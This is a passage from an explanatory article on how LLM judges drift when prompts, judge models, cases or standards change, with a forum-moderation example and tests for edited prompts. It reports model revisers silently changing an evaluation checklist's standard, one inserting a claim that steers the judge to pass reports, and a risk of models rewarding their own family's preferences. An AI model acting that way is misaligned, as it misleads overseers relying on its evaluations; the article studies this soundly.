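That is about 1.3 percentage points. A fall of two points is only one and a half times as large, so most people would attribute it to chance. Meanwhile, the forum is blocking every joke of this kind.

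A revision may introduce errors without lowering the judge's overall accuracy. People often revise a prompt to correct mistakes they have noticed, and Kleinkop and colleagues point out that such corrections can cause new errors on cases the judge used to handle well. If an edit corrects ten old errors about slang but causes ten new ones, a judge that was 90% accurate stays at 90%.

Comparing the verdicts post by post makes a shift easier to detect, but less so when verdicts also vary at random. If ten verdicts change from right to wrong and none change the other way, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 500 tests. Suppose random variation also turns 15 right verdicts wrong and 15 wrong ones right, which together make up 6% of the posts. The moderators then see 25 changes for the worse and 15 for the better, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about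 15% of the time.

No calculation can reveal a shift if the test contains no posts of the affected kind. Asgari and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a revised checklist on reports from four simulated cloud systems. The revision passed the test because it changed none of the judge's verdicts on those reports. But on eight other systems, the judge's pass rate for correct reports fell from 95.8% to 70.8%.

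### Checklists that models revised

That result comes from a series of experiments in which a language model repeatedly reviews a judge's checklist. The judge again grades security reports on simulated cloud systems, comparing each report with an inventory of the system. In one of the 12 systems, a folder of payroll files is open to the public and logging is off, so nobody could find out who had read the files. A correct report mentions both problems and may leave out minor ones.

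Each system has nine reports. Three are correct and six have a fault, such as a missed weakness, an invented one or an exaggerated danger. One faulty report tests whether a checklist can catch an omission that its author did not foresee. For this report, the researchers added another real weakness to the inventory, which they never showed to the models that revised the checklists. In the payroll example, it is a set of access keys that nobody has changed for 400 days. A report that was correct before the addition now omits a real problem and should fail.

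The researchers started from two checklists, both made up of yes/no questions. A report passes only if the judge answers "yes" to every question.

The first was the hand-written checklist, with six questions per system. It passed 97.2% of the correct reports but caught none of the 12 unplanned faults.

Claude Opus drafted the second checklist and revised it once after seeing 36 reports labelled with the correct verdicts. The model learned from these that advice on repairs was optional, and it added an open-ended question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This "label-taught" checklist passed 83.3% of the correct reports and caught every unplanned fault.

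Claude models then reviewed each checklist for four rounds, without receiving any reports or labels. Their instructions were to look for ambiguity, gaps, questions that another judge might misread and faults that no question would catch. In some series, Opus either had to keep the number of questions the same or could only delete and merge them. The table shows the main result for each starting checklist after four rounds.

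| Reviser | Correct reports passed (hand-written start) | Unplanned faults caught (label-taught start) |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, same number of questions | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting and merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written checklist became too strict because the revisers added requirements that were not part of the task. In the payroll example, Opus's final version had nine questions, three of which each failed every correct report. These three required advice on repairs, a mention of missing logs on a second storage account, and a mention of at least one minor gap in protection. This version caught 91.7% of the unplanned faults, but mostly because it failed almost every report.

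Each of these additions might look sensible to someone reading the checklist, but small error rates add up when a report must pass every question, just as they do when a model judges one text under many policies. Ten questions that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports could together fail about 40% of them.

In the label-taught checklist, the revisions instead removed or weakened the open-ended question. Opus removed it from nearly every system's checklist, and in one of its notes called it "the vague completeness check". It also criticized the question's example for hinting at nonexistent weaknesses in keys and credentials. The inventory did contain such a weakness, the unchanged access keys, but Opus had not been given the inventory. Sonnet usually kept the question but turned it into a list of expected items, so an omission that was not on the list no longer counted. For some systems,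 Haiku added a statement that the inventory contained no further weakness, which more or less instructed the judge to answer "yes".

The faults that the judge stopped catching with this checklist were all unplanned. It still caught all 60 faults that the researchers had planned from the start, so a test containing only those would have shown no loss.

The instructions probably contributed to these results, since a request for gaps and a rule that incomplete reports should fail both encourage additions. The revisers also could not have known that the open-ended question came from labelled reports. A note on why each question was there, like the record of prompt changes that Spotify's researchers recommend, might have saved the question, though this study did not test that. The hand-written checklist did have a gap, and a security team might prefer reports with advice on repairs. But that decision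 belongs to the team, and the reviser made it without telling anyone that the standard had changed.

Asgari and colleagues used few reports and graded each version only once, so a difference of a few points means little. But the fall from 97.2% to 5.6% is far too large to be chance. Replacing the judge would not have exposed the fault, since Opus, Sonnet and Haiku all passed 5.6% of the correct reports when they used the same revised checklist. But models from other companies might add or remove different things.

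### How accuracy could have risen

Developers often build a test set by planting faults in good examples, so most of the cases should fail. Let f be the share of cases that should fail, c the share of those that the judge catches, and p the share of correct cases that it passes:

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,c + (1-f)\,p$$

The original hand-written checklist caught 83.3% of faulty reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones. After Opus's first run, the checklist caught 98.6% of faulty reports but passed only 2 of the 36 correct ones (5.6%). On a test set with 90% faulty reports, accuracy would have risen from about 85% to 89%, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have accepted the new checklist. With equal numbers of correct and faulty reports, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 52%.

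The forum's moderators could make the same mistake by collecting hundreds of cruel jokes and only a few harmless ones. A stricter rule would then nearly always look better.

### Which questions the revisers removed

To see which questions were useful, Asgari and colleagues divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the questions that failed it. If k questions failed a report, each receives 1/k of the credit when the report was faulty, or 1/k of the blame when it was correct. This share is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory of dividing a joint result. In the payroll example, all three excessive questions failed each of the three correct reports, so each question received 3 × ⅓, or one report's worth of blame.

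The revisers deleted many useful questions and hardly any harmful ones. Of the 186 questions they deleted across all the series, 78 had at least one "unique catch", a faulty report that no other question failed and that would pass if the question were deleted. Only two of the 186 had contributed to failing a correct report.

The researchers used these measures to decide which changes to accept. They blocked the deletion of any question that caught something the others missed, blocked any added question that failed a correct report, and froze all questions that came from people or labels. With these rules together, nine of the ten series that allowed more than deleting and merging stayed within five points of their starting quality on systems held back for testing. Without the freeze, the other rules could not protect the open-ended question, because each system had only one report with an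 unplanned fault. When the researchers held that report back for testing, the question appeared to catch nothing that the others missed.

### Why the model's own tests agreed

Before these experiments, the researchers had tried to repair the model-written draft of the checklist, which passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. A model wrote 72 test reports and labeled each with its intended verdict. A judge graded them with the checklist, and the model revised the checklist wherever the judge's verdict differed from the intended one. In every round, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 reports. After three rounds, the checklist still passed 5.6% of the real correct reports.

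The model had based its "correct" test reports on its own idea of a good report, so they included advice on repairs. The checklist required that advice, so the reports passed. The tests could check whether the judge applied the checklist as the model intended, but they could not detect that the model had misunderstood the task.

The forum would have the same problem if it used a model to write examples for its revised rule. If the model treated jokes about mental illness as acceptable only when supportive, all its "allowed" examples would be supportive. The evaluator could classify every one correctly and still block the joke about depression and the washing-up.

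The 36 labelled reports exposed the misunderstanding because they included reports that should pass without any advice. After a single revision based on them, the share of correct reports that the checklist passed rose to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and it still caught every fault. Each label was a pass or a fail, with no explanation. In this task the labels came from how the researchers had built the reports, although the reviser was told that security analysts had supplied them.

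Asgari and colleagues also tested the idea with human labels from RAGTruth, a public collection of AI-written answers and news summaries in which annotators had marked claims that the source text did not support. Asked why the software company Oracle has two chief executives, an AI answered that the founder had stepped down from the job. The annotators accepted this answer, but it failed the model-written checklist for drawing a conclusion that went beyond the source. The reviser learned from another 48 labelled answers and summaries that people allowed light inference, paraphrase and slight errors in minor details.

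This lesson raised the pass rate for faithful responses in the held-out test set from 42.9% to 71.4%. Another round of review, without labels, lowered it to 46.4%. The reviser had removed the allowance for errors in minor details, on the grounds that a misquoted number was still unfaithful. That is a reasonable opinion, but the annotators had applied a different standard.

The same thing happened with a set of conversation summaries, where one round of review cut the share of accurate summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%. Restricting the reviser to deleting and merging questions was safer, but the share still fell to 70.6% after two rounds, apparently because merging had produced longer questions that were harder to satisfy.

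None of these tasks involves ethics, and their labels are fairly clear. A model that reviews the forum's rule would have more room to substitute its own standard, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a joke demeaning. The moderators can use a model to find unclear wording, but they need their own verdicts to check whether its corrections keep their intended meaning.

### General advice that helps one task and harms another

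A change meant to improve a prompt can also fail because it suits some of the prompt's tasks better than others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested common advice on writing prompts with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to extract data in a fixed format, answer questions only from supplied sources, and follow instructions such as writing a certain number of bullet points.

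In the first version of the study, from January 2026, a general set of instructions lowered Llama's extraction success rate from 100% to 90%. On questions with supplied sources, Llama fell from 93.3% to 80% and Qwen from 93.3% to 86.7%. Both models got better at following instructions. Commey suggests that telling a model to be helpful and comprehensive encouraged it to add claims the sources did not contain. These sets had only 15 to 20 cases each, so every change is a difference of one or two answers.

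Commey later expanded each set to 30 cases and separated the effects of different additions. The table shows how many cases passed every check with the original prompt, with general rules added to the user's request, and with the full set of general instructions in the system message.

| Task and model | Original | General rules added | Full general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 2 | 28 |
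| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answers from sources, Llama | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Answers from sources, Qwen | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Following instructions, Qwen | 20 | 17 | 19 |

Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is much too large to dismiss as chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Since the same rules clearly hurt only Qwen, an operator can't assume that an edit tested on one model is safe on another. Even guidance written to avoid conflicting with the tasks cut Qwen's source-based correct answers to 21 and Llama's to 16.

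General instructions slightly harmed extraction in the first version of the study and helped it enormously in the second. The likely reason is that the first version accepted correctly formatted data with other text around it, while the second usually required the whole response to be in the right format. Changing the test can therefore change how well a prompt scores as much as changing the prompt can.

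These prompts were for doing tasks, not judging, and simple programs checked the answers for things like citation marks and expected words. But an evaluator also has several jobs at once, so an instruction to "consider every possible harm" might help it notice the danger implied by the clinic joke and also make it block harmless jokes about panic attacks.

### When the verdicts become training data

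*When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, found that rubric edits could preserve benchmark results while lowering accuracy elsewhere by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the resulting labels took on the same shift.

If an evaluator only reports scores, the damage is fairly easy to repair. The operator can correct the scores by restoring the old prompt and rerunning it on the saved outputs. Decisions based on the wrong scores may still need review.

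An evaluator that labels training data passes its errors on to the model trained on that data. Suppose the forum uses its tightened rule to label 200,000 posts, then trains a small classifier on them to save money. If 2% of the posts are jokes that members make about their own illness, as in the test set, about 4,000 harmless posts will be labeled "blocked". Because nearly all of these jokes are mislabeled, the classifier learns to block them, though the moderators never forbade them. If the same number of errors were scattered at random across the posts, most of the jokes would be labeled correctly, and the classifier could learn the right rule from them.

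Restoring the old prompt does not change the classifier. The moderators have to find the labels that came from the faulty version, judge those posts again and retrain the classifier. If they did not record which prompt produced each label, they may have to judge all 200,000 posts again. They also have to find any other models trained on the same labels or on the classifier's verdicts.

They might not notice the problem. If they test the classifier on posts that the same evaluator labelled, it and the evaluator will agree on the jokes about members' own illnesses, and the agreement will look like accuracy. The 72 reports that a model wrote to test its own checklist have the same flaw.

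Using verdicts as rewards can make the change even harder to notice. Asgari and colleagues warn that if a model revises the checklist used to train its own family of models, the training may reward agreement with the family's preferences instead of success at the task. They did not train a model to test this, but their security example shows how it could happen. A model rewarded under Opus's revised checklist would learn to include advice on repairs, the pass rate would rise, and its developers might conclude that the reports were improving. Returning to the hand-written checklist might not undo this. That checklist passes a correct report with or without such advice, so further training would do little to remove the advice.

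## Drift when nobody has edited the prompt

An evaluator's verdicts can also become wrong while its prompt stays the same, because the judge model, the cases or the ethical standard has changed. These causes are easier to tell apart if the forum has both the evaluator and the moderators rejudge posts from last year.

| What has changed | Evaluator's verdicts on last year's posts | Moderators' verdicts on the same posts | Easily mistaken for |
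|---|---|---|---|
| The judge model | Change | Stay the same | Better or worse posts |
| The cases | Stay the same | Stay the same | A stricter or more lenient judge |
| The ethical standard | Stay the same | Change | An unreliable judge, or no problem at all |

### The same papers under successive models

Some of the clearest evidence on replaced judge models comes from peer review. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) had twenty models review ICLR submissions before the conference had made its decisions, so no model could have learned them in training. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance.

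Five successive versions of Claude Opus, released between February and September 2026, accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the main sample of 24 papers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 79%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released ten weeks later, accepted 8%. Rerunning the oldest and newest Opus versions changed only one verdict for each, so random variation explains very little of the difference. On a random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell from 62% with the oldest version to 10% with the newest. All 95 papers whose verdict changed between those two versions went from accepted to rejected.

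The study then checked whether the instructions were responsible. The standard prompt included a calibration sentence telling the model that most submissions are rejected and that it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. One variation removed this sentence, and another replaced it with a stated acceptance rate of about 30%. A third substituted a single line for the system prompt of the program that ran the model. The table shows the share of papers accepted.

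| Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 82% | 12% | 79% | 8% |
| No calibration sentence | 95% | 21% | 92% | 29% |
| Acceptance rate stated | 92% | 12% | – | – |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | – | – |

These changes moved any one model's share by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Telling Opus 4.6 to accept about 30% of papers didn't help, presumably because the model receives one paper at a time and can't count how many it has already accepted.

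The prompt variations didn't change the criteria for a good paper, unlike the checklists that Asgari and colleagues compared, so this doesn't show that the judge model generally matters more than the prompt. But an operator who tests every small rewording of the prompt and accepts model updates untested is probably checking the less important change.

The Opus versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger. On 57 further papers, their estimates of each paper's rank among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean perfect agreement), although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. An operator whose evaluator produces scores could therefore set a new cutoff for each version. When each Opus version accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 before. The new cutoffs made the versions more consistent with each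 other, but not measurably closer to the human reviewers.

### Finding more faults or setting a higher bar

A newer judge may reject more papers because it notices more faults or because it tolerates fewer. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested these two explanations by removing the ratings and recommendations from the reviews and having both Opus versions rate the remaining critiques without seeing the papers. The table gives the share accepted across 79 papers. Two of the figures are calculated from the study's separate samples.

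| Critique written by | Original review | Critique rated by Opus 4.6 | Critique rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 65% | 28% | 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | 14% | 0% | 7% |

Given the same critique, the newer version was more lenient than the older one. But it wrote such harsh critiques that neither version accepted many papers based on them. Tone explains only part of this, because a large difference remained after another model rewrote all the critiques in neutral language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for the newer version and 12 for the older one. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found support in the papers for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's, so most of the extra criticisms were not made up.

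When the scorer could also read the paper, however, the newer version was 14 points harsher on the same critiques for the 22 papers tested this way. With the full text, it seems to find more faults and to treat them more severely.

On the forum, a new judge model might block more posts because it recognises insinuations that the old one missed. Some of those additional blocks would be correct under the existing rule, so a jump in blocked posts after an update doesn't by itself show that the new model is worse. The peer-review figures also don't show which version was right, because human reviewers gave 31% of their ratings on the accept side, well below the oldest Opus version and well above the newest.

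### Newer judges are not always stricter

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They used three pairs of successive open-weight models to score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.

Mistral Small 3.2 failed differently, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so a moderator who read a sample of its explanations would have found nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores, and the model did not have this problem when it judged code.

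Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average score barely changed. A new cutoff can correct a judge that has become uniformly stricter, but not one that ranks the cases differently or gives nearly everything the same score.

### A judge that changed during a study

In these experiments the researchers knew which model they were using. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, discovered a change after judging had begun. He asked twelve language models 900 questions and collected the citations in their answers. Database searches confirmed some citations, and a judge model with web access classified the other 31,980 as real, fabricated or unverifiable.

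The records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi used the order of the verdicts in the output file. He divided the verdicts into three periods by how much checking the judge reported.

| Period | Citations | Judged with no checking | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

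Naboulsi had several reasons to suspect the judge, although anyone who saw only the rise in fabricated citations would probably have blamed the models that wrote them. The mix of models, questions and instructions was almost the same in every period. Even for questions about well-known works, the share of citations judged real fell from 66% to 55% between the first and second periods. Skipped checks couldn't explain the shift, because the fabricated share also rose among citations the judge had checked, and it stayed high after the judge went back to checking nearly everything.

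Stronger evidence came from judging 500 of the same citations again with identical prompts, after the judge's checking had recovered. The table shows how many of the 250 citations from each period were judged real, fabricated and unverifiable, in that order.

| Citations from | Original verdicts | Verdicts when judged again |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 121, 83, 46 | 120, 111, 19 |
| Second period | 105, 112, 33 | 119, 117, 14 |

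The two batches looked quite different originally but nearly the same when one judge assessed both, so most of the original difference came from the judge. Over time it left fewer cases undecided, and it later labeled as fabricated 29 of the 46 citations it had called unverifiable in the first period. It rarely changed a verdict from real to fabricated or from fabricated to real.

This doesn't show whether the judge had become less accurate. Naboulsi's labels agreed with the judge's verdicts on 86% of 71 citations from the first period and 73% of 30 from the second. With so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from a five-point improvement to a 30-point decline. Nobody else checked his labels.

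The cause of the change is also unknown. The supplier might have changed the model or its search tool, or websites might have started blocking access, as some publishers' sites did. A judge that searches the web depends on all of these, so the forum would have the same problem if its evaluator searched to check whether a joke referred to a real attack.

### What pinning a version prevents

Operators can guard against some of these changes by pinning the judge model, which means requesting a particular version, such as the dated "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of a name that the supplier can redirect. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that the model behind the name "chat-latest" was updated on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. An evaluator that used this name would have received a new judge both times, even if nobody at the forum had edited anything.

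Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give examples of what else can change between versions. They ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each, by hand through the web interface. For one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested data file, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one. Opus 4.5 wrapped some results in information that nobody had asked for.

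A change of format can look like a change of judgement. Suppose the forum's software expects a bare 0 or 1 and treats any answer it can't read as "allowed". If a new judge model adds a sentence of explanation, the number of blocked posts will fall, and the moderators may conclude that the new model is too lenient.

One result suggested that a model had changed within a single version. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the next day the model's output failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suspect that the supplier silently changed the model. But they also saw identical prompts succeed in one run and fail in another, so this failure could have been random. Their study is too small to show how often such changes happen.

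An Anthropic report that Zhang and Yang cite gives better evidence that a fixed model name is not a complete guarantee against drift. In 2025, three faults in Anthropic's own systems degraded Claude's answers although the interface for developers had not changed. One fault misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Zhang and Yang also point out that a supplier's dated model name does not freeze the weights. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can keep a copy and use a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that it hasn't changed.

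Pinning a supplier's model also works only temporarily. OpenAI labels its models as active, deprecated (still available, but with a shutdown date) or shut down. According to the website Private DevOps, OpenAI told developers on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down six dated versions, including gpt-5-2025-08-07, on 11 December, and that requests for them would then return an error. It's unclear whether switching to an undated name would help. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks whether the name "gpt-5-mini" will still work after the dated version disappears, and which model it will then refer to.

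The forum therefore has to compare the old and new judges before the shutdown date, after which it can't run the old one. The two may differ considerably. When Zhang and Yang compared dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on their larger set of proposals, the newer model was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and a third of the proposals ended up on the other side of the cutoff.

### When the cases change

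Pinning doesn't account for changes in what people post. A news story about an attack might double the number of cruel jokes, which would raise the share of blocked posts even though the evaluator was working as before. That increase alone would not give moderators a reason to loosen the rule.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. In a made-up example, members post 200 cruel jokes a day and the evaluator blocks 90% of them. Later they post 300 a day, half in new slang, and the evaluator blocks 90% of the ordinary ones but only 40% of those in new slang.

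| | Cruel jokes | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After | 300 | 195 | 105 |

The number of blocked jokes hardly changes, while the number that get through rises fivefold. Fresh human labels on recent posts would reveal the problem, but rerunning the evaluator on old posts wouldn't.

The same judge can also behave very differently on two sets of cases that seem alike. Under the same instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the new conference papers in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* but 28% of a set from the previous year's conference. The study selected the two sets in different ways, so they weren't strictly comparable. All five models that reviewed both sets ranked the new papers somewhat higher, and many of the new papers fell just above Opus 4.6's low bar for acceptance.

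The gap between the oldest and newest Opus versions also depended on the choice of cases. It was 68 points on the new papers but only 14 on the older ones. A forum that tested a new judge model only on last year's posts could underestimate how much its judgments of this year's posts would differ from the old model's.

### When the standard moves and the rule text does not

Sometimes people stop agreeing with an evaluator's verdicts even though neither the evaluator nor the kind of post it judges has changed. This isn't strictly silent drift, because the verdicts stay the same, which also makes the disagreement hard to detect.

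New slang can make a rule outdated even when the moderators' principles haven't changed. Suppose the clinic joke becomes so popular that members start using "gone axe-shopping" to mean entering psychiatric care. Someone then posts, "My ex has gone axe-shopping again, so lock your doors." The moderators would want to block this because it presents people with a mental illness as dangerous, but a judge model unfamiliar with the phrase may treat it as a remark about tools. The rule text needs a line that explains the new meaning but still allows the phrase in a thread about building a fence.

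The moderators may also change their view of a familiar word. For example, an invented post reads: "My autocorrect is completely schizo today. It has changed 'love' to 'lobe' four times." The forum's rule allows the post because it doesn't target a named person or present anyone as dangerous. If members with schizophrenia later persuade the moderators that using the diagnosis as an insult is demeaning, "allowed" becomes the wrong verdict, although the evaluator is still applying the written rule correctly. The old reference label is also "allowed", so a test against the old labels would show perfect agreement.

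Views can also become more permissive. If the forum once banned the word "lunatic" and members with a diagnosis have since adopted it as a friendly greeting, the evaluator will keep blocking their posts until somebody edits the rule. The moderators will probably hear about this error sooner than the opposite one, because people whose posts disappear tend to complain, whereas moderators find out about a post that should no longer be allowed only if a reader reports it.

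A vaguer rule would keep up with the changed standard only by luck. If the text simply banned "demeaning" jokes, a newer judge model trained on more recent writing might already treat the autocorrect joke as demeaning, without any edit to the prompt. But when the verdict changed, and in which direction, would depend on the model's training data, and the moderators might disagree with the new verdict. If they had pinned an older model, the verdict might never change.

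When moderators label new posts by the new standard, they will disagree with the evaluator more often and may think the judge model has deteriorated. They can check by relabelling some old posts without seeing their earlier verdicts. If they now block jokes they used to allow, while the evaluator's verdicts on those jokes haven't changed, the disagreement comes from a shift in the moderators' standard rather than in the judge model.

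Even then, the forum may not have adopted a new standard. Different moderators may have labelled the posts, or the same ones may have judged a borderline joke differently on another day. If the disagreement persists after they discuss the posts, whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide whether the new view is now the forum's standard. If it is, both the rule text and the old reference labels need correcting.

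## Testing an edited prompt before it is used

After the forum's moderators edit the rule text, they can test the new prompt before using it on members' posts. Ordinary software tests won't help much, because the program around the prompt hasn't changed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists updated prompts among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour without visibly changing its code. In regulated fields such as healthcare, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator.

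The edited prompt needs a test of its own, which takes six steps:

1. Write down which verdicts the edit should change and which it should leave alone.
2. Collect cases of both kinds, and have people label them under the new standard without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
3. Set the limits for accepting the edit.
4. Run the old and new prompts on the same cases with the same judge model.
5. Read every unexpected flip and every case that should have flipped but didn't.
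6. Accept, revise or reject the edit according to the limits.

### Cases that should flip and cases that should not

The moderators should write down the intended change before they see any new verdicts, because afterwards they may be tempted to defend whatever the evaluator did. For the clause on danger, they could write: "The evaluator should now block jokes that present people with a mental illness as dangerous, including jokes that only hint at it. All other verdicts should stay the same." Each of these two sentences needs its own set of test cases.

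Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *Jev-Guard*, using a guard model that reviews the actions of AI agents. They edited five kinds of rule, such as who may receive a file or how long a company may keep data. For each kind, they wrote six cases where the edit changed the right verdict and six where it did not. Their model gives two separate outputs for each case.

| Output | Right on the 30 cases that should change | Right on the 30 that should not |
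|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "violation" | 21 | 30 |
| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 30 | 24 |

When Hu and colleagues cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the first output wrongly stayed at "compliant" for all six affected cases, but it was right on six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which both limits permit. The second output correctly changed on all six affected cases but wrongly marked the six 14-day cases as unsafe.

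Failures can also be concentrated in one group of cases. The same model chooses which policy to apply by working through a tree of headings. Adding one level of headings lowered its accuracy from 95% to 86% on 200 cases from four subjects. All the new errors were in cybersecurity, where correct choices fell from 40 to 22 out of 50, while the other three subjects kept perfect scores. These tests are small, and the researchers wrote the rule-edit cases themselves instead of taking them from real use, so the percentages are weak evidence about other guard models. But the results show why the forum should count flips separately for each group an edit might affect.

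Some systems that repair rules automatically also separate the two kinds of case. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model edits a guardrail's formal rules using one list of examples to repair and another of examples to keep. Before changing a rule, the model must check whether any of the examples to keep depend on it.

### Labelling the cases

The moderators can label both sets at once by answering the three yes/no questions from the LinkedIn-style version of the rule. Applying the formulas for the old and revised rules to their answers gives a verdict under each rule, and posts whose verdicts differ belong in the set that should flip. It also helps to ask the moderators for an overall verdict, because if they want to allow a post that the formula blocks, the rule text may not express what they decided.

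Reviewers should judge the test cases without seeing the evaluator's verdicts or reasons, which could persuade them. *PolicyShiftGuard* provides some indirect evidence for this. Reviewers who saw the proposed labels accepted them more often than blind reviewers chose the same labels. The two groups had different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure persuasion exactly, but it suggests that people accept some verdicts they would not have chosen.

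A random sample of posts would contain few borderline jokes, so the moderators need to add more. Weng and colleagues likewise added ambiguous cases in their study of safety judges. A set like this reveals more mistakes, but its error rate will be higher than the rate on ordinary posts.

The person who edits the prompt should work with only some of the labelled posts and not see the rest until the final test. Otherwise the editor can add a phrase for each difficult post, and the prompt may do well on those posts alone. Close variants of a post should all go in the same set. If the editor practises on the clinic joke, a version about a hardware shop that has locked up its chainsaws is no longer a fair test. *AdaGuard* also keeps related variants of a case on one side of the split between training and test data. People should write and label the final cases, since a model that does both may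 repeat the same misreading of the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose the moderators set aside 1,000 posts that the editor has never seen (all figures here are invented). The revised rule changes the right verdict on 200 of them. The other 800 should keep their verdicts, half "allowed" and half "blocked", and the old prompt judges all 800 correctly. The moderators decide in advance to accept the new prompt only if the verdict flips on at least 90% of the 200 posts, at most 2% of the 800, and at most 5% of any group whose verdicts should stay the same.

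| Group | Right verdict, old rule | Right verdict, new rule | Posts | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes that openly call people with a mental illness violent | allowed | blocked | 100 | 96 |
| Jokes that only hint at it, like the clinic joke | allowed | blocked | 100 | 74 |
| Jokes about the author's own illness | allowed | allowed | 100 | 14 |
| Other acceptable jokes about mental illness | allowed | allowed | 150 | 5 |
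| Serious posts about illness and violence | allowed | allowed | 50 | 1 |
| Posts on other subjects | allowed | allowed | 100 | 0 |
| Jokes about a named person's illness | blocked | blocked | 400 | 4 |

Of the 200 posts that should flip, 170 do, or 85%. Another 200 jokes of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p̂ is the observed share and n the number of posts, its ends are

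$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true share. Here the interval runs from 79% to 89%, so the prompt's true share is probably below the 90% limit. For the whole interval to lie above 90%, at least 189 of the 200 posts would have to flip. The calculation assumes the posts are independent, so two hundred versions of the clinic joke would provide much less evidence than two hundred different jokes.

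Among the 800 posts that should keep their verdicts, 24 flip, 20 towards "blocked" and 4 towards "allowed". McNemar's test asks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the posts whose verdicts stayed the same and treats each flip as the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{24}{0}+\binom{24}{1}+\binom{24}{2}+\binom{24}{3}+\binom{24}{4}}{2^{24}} \approx 0.0015$$

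or about one in 650. The new prompt is therefore almost certainly stricter on posts that the revision should not affect. This conclusion is fair because half of the 800 posts started as "allowed" and half as "blocked". If 700 had started as "allowed", there would have been far more opportunities to flip towards "blocked", and the same counts would mean that 2.9% of the allowed posts and 4% of the blocked ones had changed.

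Overall accuracy would make the edit look much better. The old prompt agrees with the new labels on 800 of the 1,000 posts, or 80%. The new one agrees on 170 of the first set and 776 of the second, or 94.6% overall. Accuracy rises because the 170 corrected verdicts far outnumber the 24 new mistakes, and anyone who saw only the two percentages would probably approve the edit.

The balance between correct and wrong blocks would be different on the live forum, because posts that should flip are much rarer there than in the test. Suppose 50 of the forum's 10,000 daily posts should flip and 200 are jokes about the author's own illness. At the rates in the test, the new prompt would correctly block about 42 jokes a day that the old one allowed, and wrongly block 28 that members made about their own illness.

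The edit fails all three limits, so the moderators revise it. They read the 14 jokes and find that several mention a crime, like this one: "My anxiety checked the front door nine times last night. The burglar gave up and went home." The evaluator seems to confuse jokes that contain danger with jokes that present ill people as dangerous. The editor could define "dangerous" as "likely to harm other people" and add the clinic joke as an example of a hint.

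Once the editor has read the mistakes, those posts are less useful for the next test. Another moderator can read them instead and give the editor only a description of the problem. It is safer for the forum to keep a second batch of labelled posts for testing the revised version. Either way, the next test has to cover every group again, because a fix can cause new mistakes elsewhere, as Simpson and colleagues' added instruction did.

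### Flips that would have happened anyway

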